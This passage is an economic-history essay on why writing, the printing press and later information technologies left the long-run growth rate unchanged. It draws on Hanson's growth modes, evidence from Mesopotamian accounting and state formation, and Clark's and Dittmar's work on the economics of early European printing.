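# Writing, Printing, the Telegraph and Computers: Information Revolutions That Left the Growth Rate Unchanged

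## What it means for an invention to leave the growth rate unchanged

Writing, the printing press, the electric telegraph and the digital computer are information technologies, which store, copy, send or process symbols. The first writing dates from about 3400 BCE, European printing from the fifteenth century, the telegraph from the 1830s and 1840s, and the electronic computer from the 1940s. Each made some part of handling knowledge far easier. Historians give all four a large role in the history of states, religion, science and business, but economists who study growth over thousands of years tend to give them a smaller one. World economic growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, after people took up farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Few scholars link a comparable speed-up to any of these four technologies.

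The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, that whatever the key innovations behind farming and industry were, they were "far more potent" than fire, writing, computers or plastics. Most innovations happen within an economic era and leave its basic growth rate unchanged. This is puzzling if growth comes from knowledge, as most economists think, because writing and computers seem about as close to the source of growth as an invention can get.

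### Growth rates, doubling times and growth modes

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Output can mean everything an economy produces, or that total divided by the number of people, and over long periods the two have grown very differently. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so at 2% a year output doubles in about 35 years.

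Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined. A farm raises its TFP if it gets a bigger harvest from the same workers, fields and ploughs, but not if it doubles its harvest by doubling all three. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they add up the growth that extra inputs can explain and call the remainder TFP. For this reason Moses Abramovitz, an early researcher on the subject, described it in 1956 as a measure of economists' ignorance, but it is still the usual measure of technical progress.

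A growth mode is a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. The idea in this form comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which tested how few steady growth rates could reproduce 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three rates fit well, one each for hunting, farming and industry. In the 2008 essay, Hanson rounded the results to a doubling of output about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. By the rule of 70, this means growth rose from 0.08% a year to about 4.7%, a sixtyfold increase.

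These numbers are less certain than they look. The estimates for early periods are based on population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence, so the 900-year doubling time mainly measures population growth. An invention that made ancient farmers more productive would therefore show up as an increase in their number, with hardly any rise in their income. The industrial doubling time depends on how one fits the curves. When Hanson added the growth modes together, industry doubled output every 15 years, but the fit needed an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time that has no obvious meaning. When he let the modes blend gradually, the extra mode disappeared and industry's doubling time fell to 6.3 years, with the transition from farming still unfinished at the end of the twentieth century.

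A doubling time of fifteen years is also too short for the present. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Roodman doubts that separate growth modes are needed at all and fits the whole record with one accelerating curve. The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% growth for 2026, reported by ABC News in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), implies a doubling time of nearly 23 years. Whether output in the industrial era doubles in 6 years or 23, it still grows much faster than in the farming era, when doubling took centuries.

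### Why information technologies look like a test

The knowledge-based account holds that the great changes in growth came from new ways of gathering, sharing and applying knowledge. Kuznets (1973), in *Modern Economic Growth*, suggested that economic history might divide into epochs, each with its own "epochal innovation". In an earlier book, also called *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets described the application of science to production as the defining feature of the present epoch. The historian Joel Mokyr, a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives a more detailed version. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), he argues that sustained growth required knowledge of why things work and practical recipes for making them work, with each improving the other. Precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results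 strengthened this interaction from the sixteenth century on.

We can expect knowledge to matter this much because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas a million workers need a million computers to become more productive. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, bases a theory of growth on this property of ideas. In his theory, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them.

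But an idea serves a million people only if it reaches them, so a technology that stores, copies or sends ideas across an ocean ought to do more for growth than a better plough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew roughly this conclusion in 2008, arguing that writing and science were powerful enough to structure the course of human history. *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, took this claim to predict that the largest jumps in human growth since the beginnings of culture would coincide with the arrival of writing and of scientific thinking, and Hanson thought they did not.

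Hanson, too, believes that knowledge matters. In the same post, he guesses that the key to industry was the formation of networks of science-like specialists. The 1998 paper gives a reason, which Hanson calls weak: the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Journals were therefore growing at the industrial pace before the economy was. But Hanson denies that an invention ranks among the great ones just because it concerns knowledge. Making symbols cheaper to produce doesn't necessarily add useful knowledge, since a press copies a wrong star table as cheaply as a right one.

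### Level effects and growth-rate effects

Suppose an invention makes every worker 10% more productive and takes 50 years to spread through the economy. While it spreads, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Once everyone has it, growth returns to its old rate. The invention has a level effect, meaning that output stays permanently 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, but the gap doesn't widen. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which made workplaces brighter and safer as firms adopted it but had no further direct effect on growth once the market was saturated.

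A growth-rate effect is a lasting change in the rate itself. If the same invention kept adding its 0.2 points to annual growth forever, the economy would pull steadily away from its old path. A new growth mode is a very large growth-rate effect. The table compares the three, with output as a multiple of what it would have been without the invention. The last row shows a hypothetical economy that switches overnight from doubling every 900 years to doubling every 15, which is much more abrupt than anything that really happened.

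| | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect: 10% gain, then nothing more | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Growth-rate effect: about 0.2 points a year, without end | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| New growth mode: from farming's rate to industry's | 9.7 | 94 | 8,800 |

The top two rows are identical for the first half-century, so someone living through those years could not tell from output alone, even with perfect statistics, which of the two kinds of invention they had. The bottom row differs so much that anyone would notice without statistics.

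A real new mode would start less conspicuously. Hanson describes it as a small, fast-growing part of the economy that keeps its growth rate as it becomes the whole economy. For example, a sector might make up a thousandth of output and double every 15 years, in an economy that otherwise doubles every 900 years. After 75 years, the sector is still only 3% of output, and total growth has risen only from 0.08% a year to about 0.2%. After 150 years, it is nearly half of output, and growth is above 2%. After 225 years, it is almost all of output. Fast-growing sectors are common, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the economy around them limits their growth. Rapid growth in the number of books, telegrams or computers is therefore poor evidence of a new mode, which requires the rest of the economy to speed up too.

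Many important inventions fall between the light bulb and a new mode. Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts many further inventions. The standard example is the electric dynamo, which replaced the belts and shafts that drove factory machines and then let firms lay out their factories differently. Each further invention brings its own level effect, and a long series of overlapping effects can look like a permanent rise in growth while it lasts. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of general-purpose technologies that includes writing, printing, the computer and the internet.

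They also put the printing press, the mainframe and the personal computer in a smaller class, inventions of methods of invention, together with the telescope and the microscope. These inventions make research itself cheaper, which they say leads to a sustained increase in productivity growth. Printing and computers should therefore raise the growth rate on a standard classification, which makes it more puzzling that they left it unchanged. Explaining why they might raise only the level of productivity takes some mathematics.

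The visibility of a level effect depends a good deal on the era. In the farming economy, normal growth over 50 years was about 4%, so an extra 10% gain over the same period would have more than tripled the growth rate for two generations. Yet it would leave no trace in Hanson's data, because the estimates are sparse and the model doesn't fit even swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. For writing, "no change in the growth rate" can therefore only mean no change large enough or long enough to show up in very coarse evidence.

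### The American record

The best evidence for steady growth comes from the United States, where income per person has risen by about 2% a year for some 150 years, or roughly twentyfold in total. Jones finds that a straight line fits the whole period remarkably well on a chart where each step up the axis is a doubling, though growth was faster in some decades than in others. Over that period Americans adopted electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. The most recent burst of growth, in 1995–2004, also faded. Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that output per hour grew only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate during that boom.

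The 2% line begins around 1870, a generation after the first commercial telegraphs, so it cannot show whether growth changed when the telegraph or printing arrived. Over longer periods, Roodman gives an American average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Sweden and the United Kingdom have averaged around 1.5% over two centuries. Progress can also be steady without growing at a constant percentage rate. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that TFP in many countries rises by roughly constant amounts, which would mean that its percentage growth rate slowly falls.

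A constant growth rate can also be read in two ways. The obvious reading is that each invention had only a level effect. The other, which Jones (2026) raises in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that growth would have slowed without these inventions, and that a great new technology every few decades kept it at 2%. On that reading, the computer may have done a great deal to keep growth from slowing. The American record cannot show which reading is right, because nobody can observe the United States without electricity or computers. It does show that no technology of the past 150 years multiplied the American growth rate by sixty, or even doubled it.

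### What to look for in each case

The first step in judging an information technology is to identify which information it made cheaper or faster to share, and by how much. Printing made copies cheap, but people still had to learn to read them. The telegraph made short messages fast but did little for long ones.

How much of the economy a technology touched matters at least as much as the size of the fall. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that a modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but software accounts for only about 2% of the American economy. Hanson similarly argued in IEEE Spectrum that, because of diminishing returns, no improvement confined to one small sector could set off a new era of growth. For writing, the relevant share might be temples, tax offices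 and long-distance trade, in a world where most people grew food.

Economists can judge how the telegraph and the computer affected total output from output per person and total factor productivity. For earlier periods they have to rely on population, wages and the size of towns, and an invention can easily help one city or one trade without visibly changing the world total.

The last question is how long a lag to allow between an invention and its effect on growth, and it leaves the most room for argument. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so a judgment after ten or twenty years means little. But the Industrial Revolution came some three centuries after Gutenberg's press, so a 50-year limit rules out printing as a cause of the break in growth. If the limit is 300 years, printing might have contributed, but so might nearly everything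 else that happened in Europe in between.

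## Writing in the first states

Writing is more than five thousand years old, so it has had enough time to affect growth. Any effect is hard to establish because its inventors lived long before anyone counted whole populations, and because they used it to keep accounts, which could affect food production only indirectly.

### From clay counters to written accounts

People in the Near East kept count with small clay tokens for about four thousand years before they wrote. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, in *Tokens and Writing*, traces the tokens back to around 7500 BCE. A token's shape showed what it counted. Cones, spheres and disks stood for measures of grain, and a tetrahedron for a unit of labour. By about 3300 BCE there were more elaborate tokens for a sheep, a jar of oil, a garment or an ingot of metal.

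In the fourth millennium BCE, officials began to enclose sets of tokens in clay balls and roll a carved seal over the surface. Nobody could check the contents without breaking the ball, which is probably why some officials also pressed the tokens into the soft outside. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a flat tablet could replace the ball. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) describes the tablets that followed as essentially numerical, with a sign for the kind of goods beside the quantity. Around 3300 BCE, scribes in Uruk, the largest city of the time in what is now southern Iraq, developed these records into the first true script, proto-cuneiform, which they pressed into wet clay with a stylus. The clay hardened almost at once in the dry heat and nobody could reuse it, so the accounts survived in great numbers (Nissen, Damerow and Englund, 1993,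 *Proto-cuneiform*).

Not everyone accepts that tokens turned into writing. In a 1993 review, which Buccellati (2005) summarises, Piotr Michalowski objected that the tokens are too varied, and too widely scattered over regions and millennia, to have been one system of signs. He also doubted that writing grew directly out of counting, and pointed to the social and political changes of the late fourth millennium. Schmandt-Besserat's *Tokens in China, Europe and Africa* (2012) partly answers him by noting that people in many parts of the world used similar counters and crediting Uruk's state administration with turning them into a script. The numerals are the safest link between tokens and writing, because the marks on some clay balls exactly match the number signs on early tablets. On either view, the administration came before the script, so it is hard to treat writing as the cause of the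 first states.

### What one account could do

One tablet from the late fourth millennium BC lists 29,086 measures of barley (roughly 135,000 litres), probably for brewing beer, and a period of 37 months. It also has two signs that specialists read as "Kushim", the name or title of an official. The tablet has no verb, which was normal according to *Archaic Lexical Texts*, part of the online cuneiform collection Oracc. Such accounts simply list commodities followed by a name or title. A reader had to know already whether Kushim had received, issued or owed the barley.

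An official could easily remember one delivery of barley, but three years of deliveries were much harder to remember, and memory alone could not settle a dispute between two people. With the tablet, a superior could work out that Kushim's barley came to about 786 measures a month, compare that with the beer the brewery had supplied, and hold Kushim accountable for any difference. The record also survived if Kushim died or changed jobs. Tokens could show a quantity, but true writing let scribes list people alongside goods and combine many transactions in one document, which Benati and colleagues regard as its advantage over the older methods.

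Almost all early writing was administrative. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earliest texts survive from Uruk, and estimates of the administrative share usually run from 85% to 90%. Most of the rest are lexical lists, in which scribes copied out the signs for metals, tools and so on. Even these may have served bookkeeping. Gabriel (2020) suggests that officials kept finding new uses for the script, and that scribes drew up the lists to supply the signs these uses required. Nobody in this period seems to have written down how to grow barley. The oldest known farming manual, the Sumerian *Farmer's Instructions*, survives in copies from around 1700 BCE, some 1,500 years after the Uruk texts.

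Very few people could have read such a manual anyway. In early Mesopotamia, reading was largely confined to the ruler's bureaucracy, and writing to scribes who trained for years. Merchants took up writing only after about 2000 BCE. Without a census, historians have to estimate literacy from counts of official posts, the number of surviving texts and a good deal of judgment. The Egyptologists John Baines and Christopher Eyre estimated that about 1% of Egyptians were literate in the third millennium BCE. William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that more than 90% of people in the Roman Empire were illiterate, even though it came three thousand years after Uruk and used a far simpler script.

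### Taxes, rations and debts

Grain is easy to tax because it ripens at a known time and keeps well, while farmers can leave cassava or yams in the ground. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2019) argue that states arose where people depended on such taxable cereals, and not simply where farming was most productive. They quote the political scientist James Scott, who wrote that "History records no cassava states". A state that taxes grain needs to know who owes how much and who has paid, and it can record both in writing.

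The same institutions had to pay out what they took in. By the late third millennium, Mesopotamian accounts commonly recorded monthly rations of about 60 litres of barley for a male worker and about 30 for a woman. With a list of workers and a standard ration, an official could work out how much grain would be needed next month. Private lending came later, and by the early second millennium loan tablets recorded the lender, the borrower, the amount and the witnesses, so a creditor could enforce a debt against someone who denied it. Babylonian kings also cancelled debts by decree, which suggests that lenders had become effective at enforcing them.

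A written debt is useful mainly between people who do not know each other well. Basu, Dickhaut and colleagues (2009) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Recordkeeping Alters Economic History by Promoting Reciprocity*. In each round, an investor received 10 units of play money for each partner, called a trustee, and chose how much to send that trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. A purely selfish trustee would keep everything, and an investor who expected this would send nothing, so both would lose the gain from trade. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds and did not know when the game would end. Some had one partner and others had five at once. Some could type notes on the screen, while the rest relied on memory.

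*Economic Decision-Making and Accounting Recordkeeping* (Miwa 2012) reports that when notes were possible, half of the players with one partner took them, compared with 78% of those with five. In the five-partner game, players who could take notes based their decisions more closely on how each partner had behaved. Trustees more often gave back half of what they had received, and investors' returns varied less in the last five rounds. These results are good evidence that records make dealing with many partners safer, but weaker evidence that they make a society richer, since none of the study's five hypotheses concerned total earnings.

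*An experimental analysis of the effect of recordkeeping over direct reciprocity* found the opposite in another experiment, with 64 students. Players dealt with each other in pairs, and record-keeping made them less generous, perhaps because it felt like being watched. The two results are compatible if records help chiefly when people have more partners than they can remember, as in a city but not a village. Consistent with this, Basu, Kirk and Waymire (2009) found in ethnographic data that societies that record transactions tend to have more trade between strangers and more specialised work, though they cannot show that the records came first.

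### Writing and the size of states

In the most direct test for Mesopotamia, Benati and colleagues coded 32 polities at fifty-year intervals between 3450 and 2900 BCE. After a polity adopted true writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings, and more images of rulers and administrators on its seals. Walls and weapons were associated with the earlier numerical tablets rather than true writing.

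The result is fragile, though. Writing spread from Uruk mainly to cities under religious elites, regardless of their size or distance from Uruk. When the researchers controlled for this and other influences on adoption, nearly all of the measured effects of writing disappeared, and only one of the measures based on seals still showed a clear link. They think religious elites may have adopted writing, which then strengthened the state. But temples that could organise hundreds of workers might well have built large halls even without scribes.

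David Stasavage (2021), in a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, used a standard worldwide sample of 186 societies and found that writing predicted the presence of a state about as strongly as land suited to cereals did. Societies with writing were also more likely to have professional officials and formal taxes. Benati and colleagues point out that most of these observations date from 1800 to 1950 CE, so they are weak evidence of how the first states arose. Neighbouring and related societies also resemble each other, so the sample amounts to fewer than 186 independent cases.

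In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to correct for this by placing societies on a family tree of the world's languages and estimating the order in which they gained each trait. In their data, 21 of 27 states had writing, compared with 16 of 147 societies without a state. They estimated that societies with writing became states at about eight times the rate of those without it. But states also adopted writing at about fifteen times the rate of other societies, so the influence seems to run both ways. In their model, no society adopts writing before it raises taxes. That agrees with the Uruk tablets, though only 83 societies had data on taxation.

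Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for an order of events in Seshat, a database that describes past societies century by century. They took nine measures for 285 polities, including population, territory, levels of government, writing, texts and money, and used a statistical technique to reduce them to two. The first accounts for 77% of the variation and rises as a polity becomes larger and more complex in every respect. The second accounts for 6% and rises when writing, texts and money advance faster than population and territory.

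On average, the second measure falls, then rises, then falls again as polities become more complex. Shin and colleagues take this to mean that polities first grew in size until they reached a "Scale Threshold", where poor information systems held them back. Polities then improved their records and money until they passed an "Information Threshold" and could grow again. Upper Egypt was near the first turning point around 3600 BCE, and south-western Iran was near the second around 3000 BCE. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers read it mostly from graphs of 414 observations, and their sample omits the Maya and the Aztecs. Larger states also don't necessarily mean greater total output, because a state can gain territory by conquest without adding to the world's harvest.

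### The Inca comparison

The Inca Empire governed millions of people without a script. Its officials kept accounts on quipus, sets of cords hanging from a main cord, whose knots represented decimal numbers by their type and position. They could record a census or a store of maize, much as an Uruk scribe recorded barley.

In Shin and colleagues' sample, the Inca heartland around Cuzco is the only society in the Americas to pass the Information Threshold, and it did so with a remarkably low information score. The score must be low partly because the scale gives most weight to writing, texts and money. Either the measure undervalues knotted cords, or a large state needs less information technology than the thresholds imply. Shin and colleagues put more emphasis on transport as an explanation, since the Incas had llamas to carry loads and most American societies had no pack animals.

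The Inca case suggests that an empire needed accounts, and that writing was only one way to keep them. If so, writing helped early states less than comparing scribes with unaided memory would suggest. Writing was apparently better than knotted cords for passing arguments, recipes and observations to strangers centuries later, but the scribes of Uruk hardly used their script for that.

### Population before and after writing

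Population has to stand in for output here, as in Hanson's estimates, because extra food in a farming economy mostly supported a larger population. Broadstreet's *The Origin of the State* bases this on the economist Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth after the adoption of farming eliminates any surplus.

The table compares two reconstructions of world population, one from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) and the other from version 3.1 of HYDE (2010), a database of past population and land use. Each growth rate is the annual average over the thousand years that follow.

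| | McEvedy and Jones: millions of people | Growth per year | HYDE: millions of people | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.03% | 18 | 0.04% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 28 | 0.05% |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 0.07% | 45 | 0.05% |
| 2000 BCE | 27 | 0.06% | 72 | 0.05% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.12% | 115 | 0.05% |
| 1 CE | 170 | | 188 | |

Neither column shows growth speeding up after 3000 BCE. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, the growth rate doubled in the previous millennium, but writing existed only in the last few centuries of that period, and in very few places. HYDE's growth rate is so steady that it probably reflects how researchers filled gaps in the data more than how population actually grew.

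The two reconstructions differ by a factor of about three for 3000 BCE, so a large change in growth could go undetected. If growth had tripled after that date, from HYDE's 0.05% a year to 0.14%, and stayed there for a thousand years, world population in 2000 BCE would have been about 184 million instead of 72 million. Those two figures differ by a slightly smaller factor than the existing estimates for that year. Even a lasting doubling of the growth rate is hard to exclude. Starting from McEvedy and Jones's 14 million, it would have led to about 240 million people in 1 CE, close to the figure that some demographers prefer. A tenfold increase can be excluded, since it would have taken HYDE's 45 million people to about 5 billion by 2000 BCE. Writing therefore did not raise growth as much as industry did, but it might have doubled the growth rate without anyone being able to tell.

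A purely regional effect would be even easier to miss. If writing had doubled the population of a country of one million people, the world total for 3000 BCE would have risen by between 2% and 7%.

Regional evidence avoids this problem but has others. According to Benati and colleagues, southern Mesopotamia's population and main cities grew strongly around 3000 BCE, as writing spread there, while northern towns without writing shrank. But the climate was becoming drier, which ruined rain-fed farming in the north and had earlier turned southern marshes into fields. Many of the southern cities' new residents had also come from elsewhere. By one estimate, the farming recorded in Uruk's later accounts was ten times as extensive as in the earlier ones, but scribes were recording more kinds of activity by then, so the fields need not have grown tenfold.

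### Why growth did not jump

The simplest explanation is that too few people used writing. If 1% of the population could read, and writing doubled what each of them produced, output would rise by about 1%. This understates the effect somewhat, because an official with a list of workers could direct the labour of hundreds who could not read it. An official could send people to the right field at the right time and check the harvest, but the yield still depended on seed, soil, water and animals. As long as scribes wrote mostly about who owed what, writing did little to spread better ways of farming.

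The state also took some of the gains. Better records let a tax collector take more from the same harvest. The Broadstreet article describes a village with no surplus, where an official can still seize part of the stored grain and the population falls as a result. In that case better records would shrink the population, and a historian who used population to measure output would conclude that output had fallen.

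Estimates based on population could also understate output. If the state took a fifth of the harvest and used none of it to feed additional farmers, output would be 25% higher than the number of people at subsistence suggests. But over a thousand years, that would add only about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. Some of the grain may also have supported useful work, since southern Mesopotamia coped with the drier climate by managing water on a larger scale.

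Writing probably brought only modest gains to the first states, because it served a small administration whose main business was to collect and distribute what others grew. Population growth is a good reason why farmers in literate states were not visibly richer than their ancestors. But if a growing population had absorbed large gains from writing, its growth would have accelerated after 3000 BCE, and the population figures show no acceleration. In Michael Kremer's model of population and technology, a larger population would even have produced more ideas and sped growth up further.

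Writing may still have raised growth much later, once more people wrote about more things. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, the growth rate doubles after 1000 BCE, in the centuries when simple alphabets spread around the Mediterranean and Greek authors began to write on medicine, mathematics and farming. If writing ever raised the growth rate of the ancient world, it most likely did so then. But iron tools spread in the same centuries and could also explain the doubling, and HYDE shows no such increase.

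## Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1600

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 there were presses in 205 European cities. Printed texts were cheap enough for merchants, lawyers and artisans to own, unlike the scribes' tablets of the first states. Historians have much better evidence for this period than for Uruk, including book prices, library catalogues and the populations of hundreds of towns, so they can look for effects far too small to show up in estimates of world population.

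### The cost of a copy

A scribe copied about 3,000 words a day, so a book of 250 modern pages took about 37 days, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) in *A Farewell to Alms*. A second copy took another 37 days. Europeans already printed from carved wooden blocks, but each block could print only the page carved into it. Gutenberg used a hand mould to cast single metal letters quickly and in large numbers. A printer could arrange the letters into a page once, print as many sheets as he expected to sell, then take the page apart and reuse the letters.

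In 1483 the Ripoli press in Italy spent 3 florins per 20 pages to typeset Plato's dialogues and printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe charged 1 florin to write out 20 pages once. Dittmar and Seabold give these figures in the research behind *New media and competition* (2019). By these figures, the cost per copy of setting out the text fell more than 300-fold.

Printing lowered the price of books by much less than it lowered the cost of copying them. Book prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011). Paper was still expensive, and a full set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. If copying had made up two-thirds of the cost of a manuscript and then became almost free, prices would have fallen by about this much.

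The size of the fall in book prices is uncertain because Clark found only 32 English prices from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different size and quality. His series shows a fall of 75% between 1450 and 1530, after which prices settled at about a third of their old level until the late eighteenth century. Dutch book prices fell roughly fivefold between 1460 and 1550. English prices may also have fallen earlier, around 1350, when paper was replacing parchment, so printing perhaps continued a century-old trend towards cheaper books.

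### Growth in the book trade

Book production also grew faster after printing. In *Historic trends in book production*, the research group AI Impacts fitted growth curves to estimates for western Europe by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. It found that production doubled about every 104 years before printing and about every 43 years afterwards. By the rule of 70, annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%.

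The figures for manuscripts and printed books are both less reliable than they look. Buringh and van Zanden estimated manuscript numbers from a sample of surviving copies, with many corrections for regions and periods that the sample covers badly. AI Impacts calls the results "extremely non-robust". For printed books, Buringh and van Zanden counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800. They made no allowance for books with no surviving copies, so the printed total is probably too low. The estimates also cover periods of 50 or 100 years, so they cannot show how suddenly the trade sped up. But only very large errors could hide an acceleration when prices were falling this much.

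The rest of the economy did not accelerate along with printing. Clark (2024), in *The Industrial Revolution*, estimates that efficiency growth in England was close to zero before 1800. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, grants that the press put scribes out of work, but argues that no innovation before the Industrial Revolution was powerful enough to raise the very low growth rates of the time by much. He holds this view even though he gives knowledge a large role in later growth.

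### Clark's arithmetic

In a 2001 paper, which Dittmar quotes, Clark called printing's effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small". The argument uses standard growth accounting, in which an economy's productivity growth is the sum of each industry's productivity growth weighted by its share of total output, so even rapid progress in a small industry adds little.

In a 2001 working paper, Clark and Levin estimated the productivity of English book production. They divided the wage of a building craftsman by the price of a standard book, reasoning that nearly all the costs of a book, including its paper, were ultimately wages. Clark reports that productivity by this measure rose 2.6% a year between the 1450s and the 1550s. It rose 0.8% a year over the next century and then stopped rising until the 1850s.

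In the first decade of the sixteenth century English printers produced about 20,000 volumes a year, worth about 0.02% of national income. By the 1550s they were producing 100,000, worth about 0.11%. Taking the larger share, the contribution of printing to national productivity growth was

0.11% × 2.6% ≈ 0.003 percentage points a year.

A century of productivity growth in printing would have made England about 0.3% richer. Productivity in cotton grew at the same rate, 2.6% a year, during the Industrial Revolution, according to figures in Clark's *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution* (2002). But cotton made up about 7% of output, so it added 0.18 percentage points a year to economic growth, about sixty times as much as printing.

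Productivity growth of 2.6% a year for a century is a 13-fold gain, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's other series, where book prices fell only fourfold. But a smaller gain would strengthen the conclusion that printing added little to growth. Relying on books' share of English income is a more serious weakness. England had presses in only three cities by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany and 56 in Italy, so books were probably a larger part of the economy elsewhere. Even if the share was ten times as large, printing would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth.

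A more basic objection is that this method values a book at its price. A merchant who learned from a cheap manual how to calculate compound interest might gain far more than the manual cost, and a customer or business partner might gain too. Clark's calculation leaves out benefits to people other than the buyer and seller, which economists call spillovers. The gains not reflected in book prices would have to be worth about 35 times the direct saving to bring printing's contribution up to 0.1 points a year. That is possible for a good manual on bookkeeping, but harder to believe of the whole trade, since religious works made up 35% of the editions that Dittmar and Seabold counted.

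### Cities with and without presses

Dittmar looked for these spillovers in city growth. There are hardly any income figures for individual cities in this period, but there are population estimates for most places that had reached 5,000 inhabitants by 1800. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for higher wages and better opportunities. A growing city was therefore probably prosperous.

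His main comparison for 1500–1600 covers 495 cities, of which 135 had a press by 1500. He adjusted for size, political status, institutions, access to water and whether a city had a university. The table gives the extra growth of the cities with early presses, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Period | Simple comparison, weighted by city size | After Dittmar's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
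| 1400–1500 | – | 7% (could be chance) |
| 1500–1600 | 22% | 21% |
| 1500–1700 | – | 30% |
| 1500–1800 | 7% | 35% |

The two columns differ so much by 1800 because printers tended to settle in large cities, which usually grew more slowly than small ones. The adjusted figures, which allow for this, look much more like a level effect than a growth-rate effect. If presses had permanently raised the growth of their cities by the amount seen in the first hundred years, the advantage would have reached about 77% by 1800. Instead, more than half of the eventual gain came in that first period.

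Printers might have picked cities that were about to boom anyway. The cities they picked had no clear advantage before 1500, which is some evidence against this. Dittmar also points to the secrecy of Gutenberg's process. Good type needed the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known printed guide to casting it appeared only in 1540. Until 1500 nearly all the printers who founded presses were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. Travel was expensive, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press than an equally promising city further away.

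This gave Dittmar a source of variation that had little to do with a city's prospects. A city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was about 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew about 3% less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 6-point difference explains the whole 3%, and having a press added about 3% ÷ 0.06, or 50%, to a city's growth. With unrounded figures the result is 0.58 in logarithms, the basis for Dittmar's headline finding that cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600. In ordinary percentages it is closer to 78%.

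As a check, he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, where Martin Luther launched the Reformation. None of these distances showed a clear effect.

The 60% figure still calls for a good deal of caution, partly because its margin of error runs from about 1% to more than 200%. Another reason is that cities further from Mainz were already growing more slowly between 1400 and 1500, the period before printing, by about 5% for the same difference in distance. Dittmar counts this as no relationship because the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it is larger than the 3% he finds after 1500. An earlier version of his paper, which compared cities within the same country, found that the more distant ones had grown faster, also imprecisely. So the evidence doesn't settle whether the region around Mainz was already growing faster.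 The 21% estimate is safer to rely on, though it does less to rule out the possibility that printers chose cities that would have grown anyway.

### Ports and merchants' manuals

Nearly all of the advantage came from ports. In a smaller set of 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300 to 1800, the ratio of 1600 population to 1500 population was about four times as high in ports with early presses as in ports without them. Inland cities with presses grew only about 10% more than other inland cities, which could easily be chance. Printers had not favored ports, since only 36% of ports had a press by 1500, compared with 43% of inland cities. But only 16 ports in this set had presses, and oceanic trade was expanding in the same century, so it is hard to attribute the whole fourfold difference to printing.

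Dittmar's explanation is that printers sold books that taught merchants the skills they needed for long-distance trade. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into business. Such books, known as commercial arithmetics, set problems on exchange rates, interest and the division of profits among partners. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and printers had issued hundreds of merchants' manuals by 1550. These skills were most valuable in places that could trade cheaply by ship.

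The benefits of printing stayed near the press because books were heavy and could be ruined by damp. Late sixteenth-century contracts show that transporting books about 360 kilometres from Lyon to Poitiers added 20% to their price. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. It was often cheaper to reprint a book than to import it. Printers' shops also became meeting places for scholars, merchants and craftsmen, and people had to be there to benefit from that contact.

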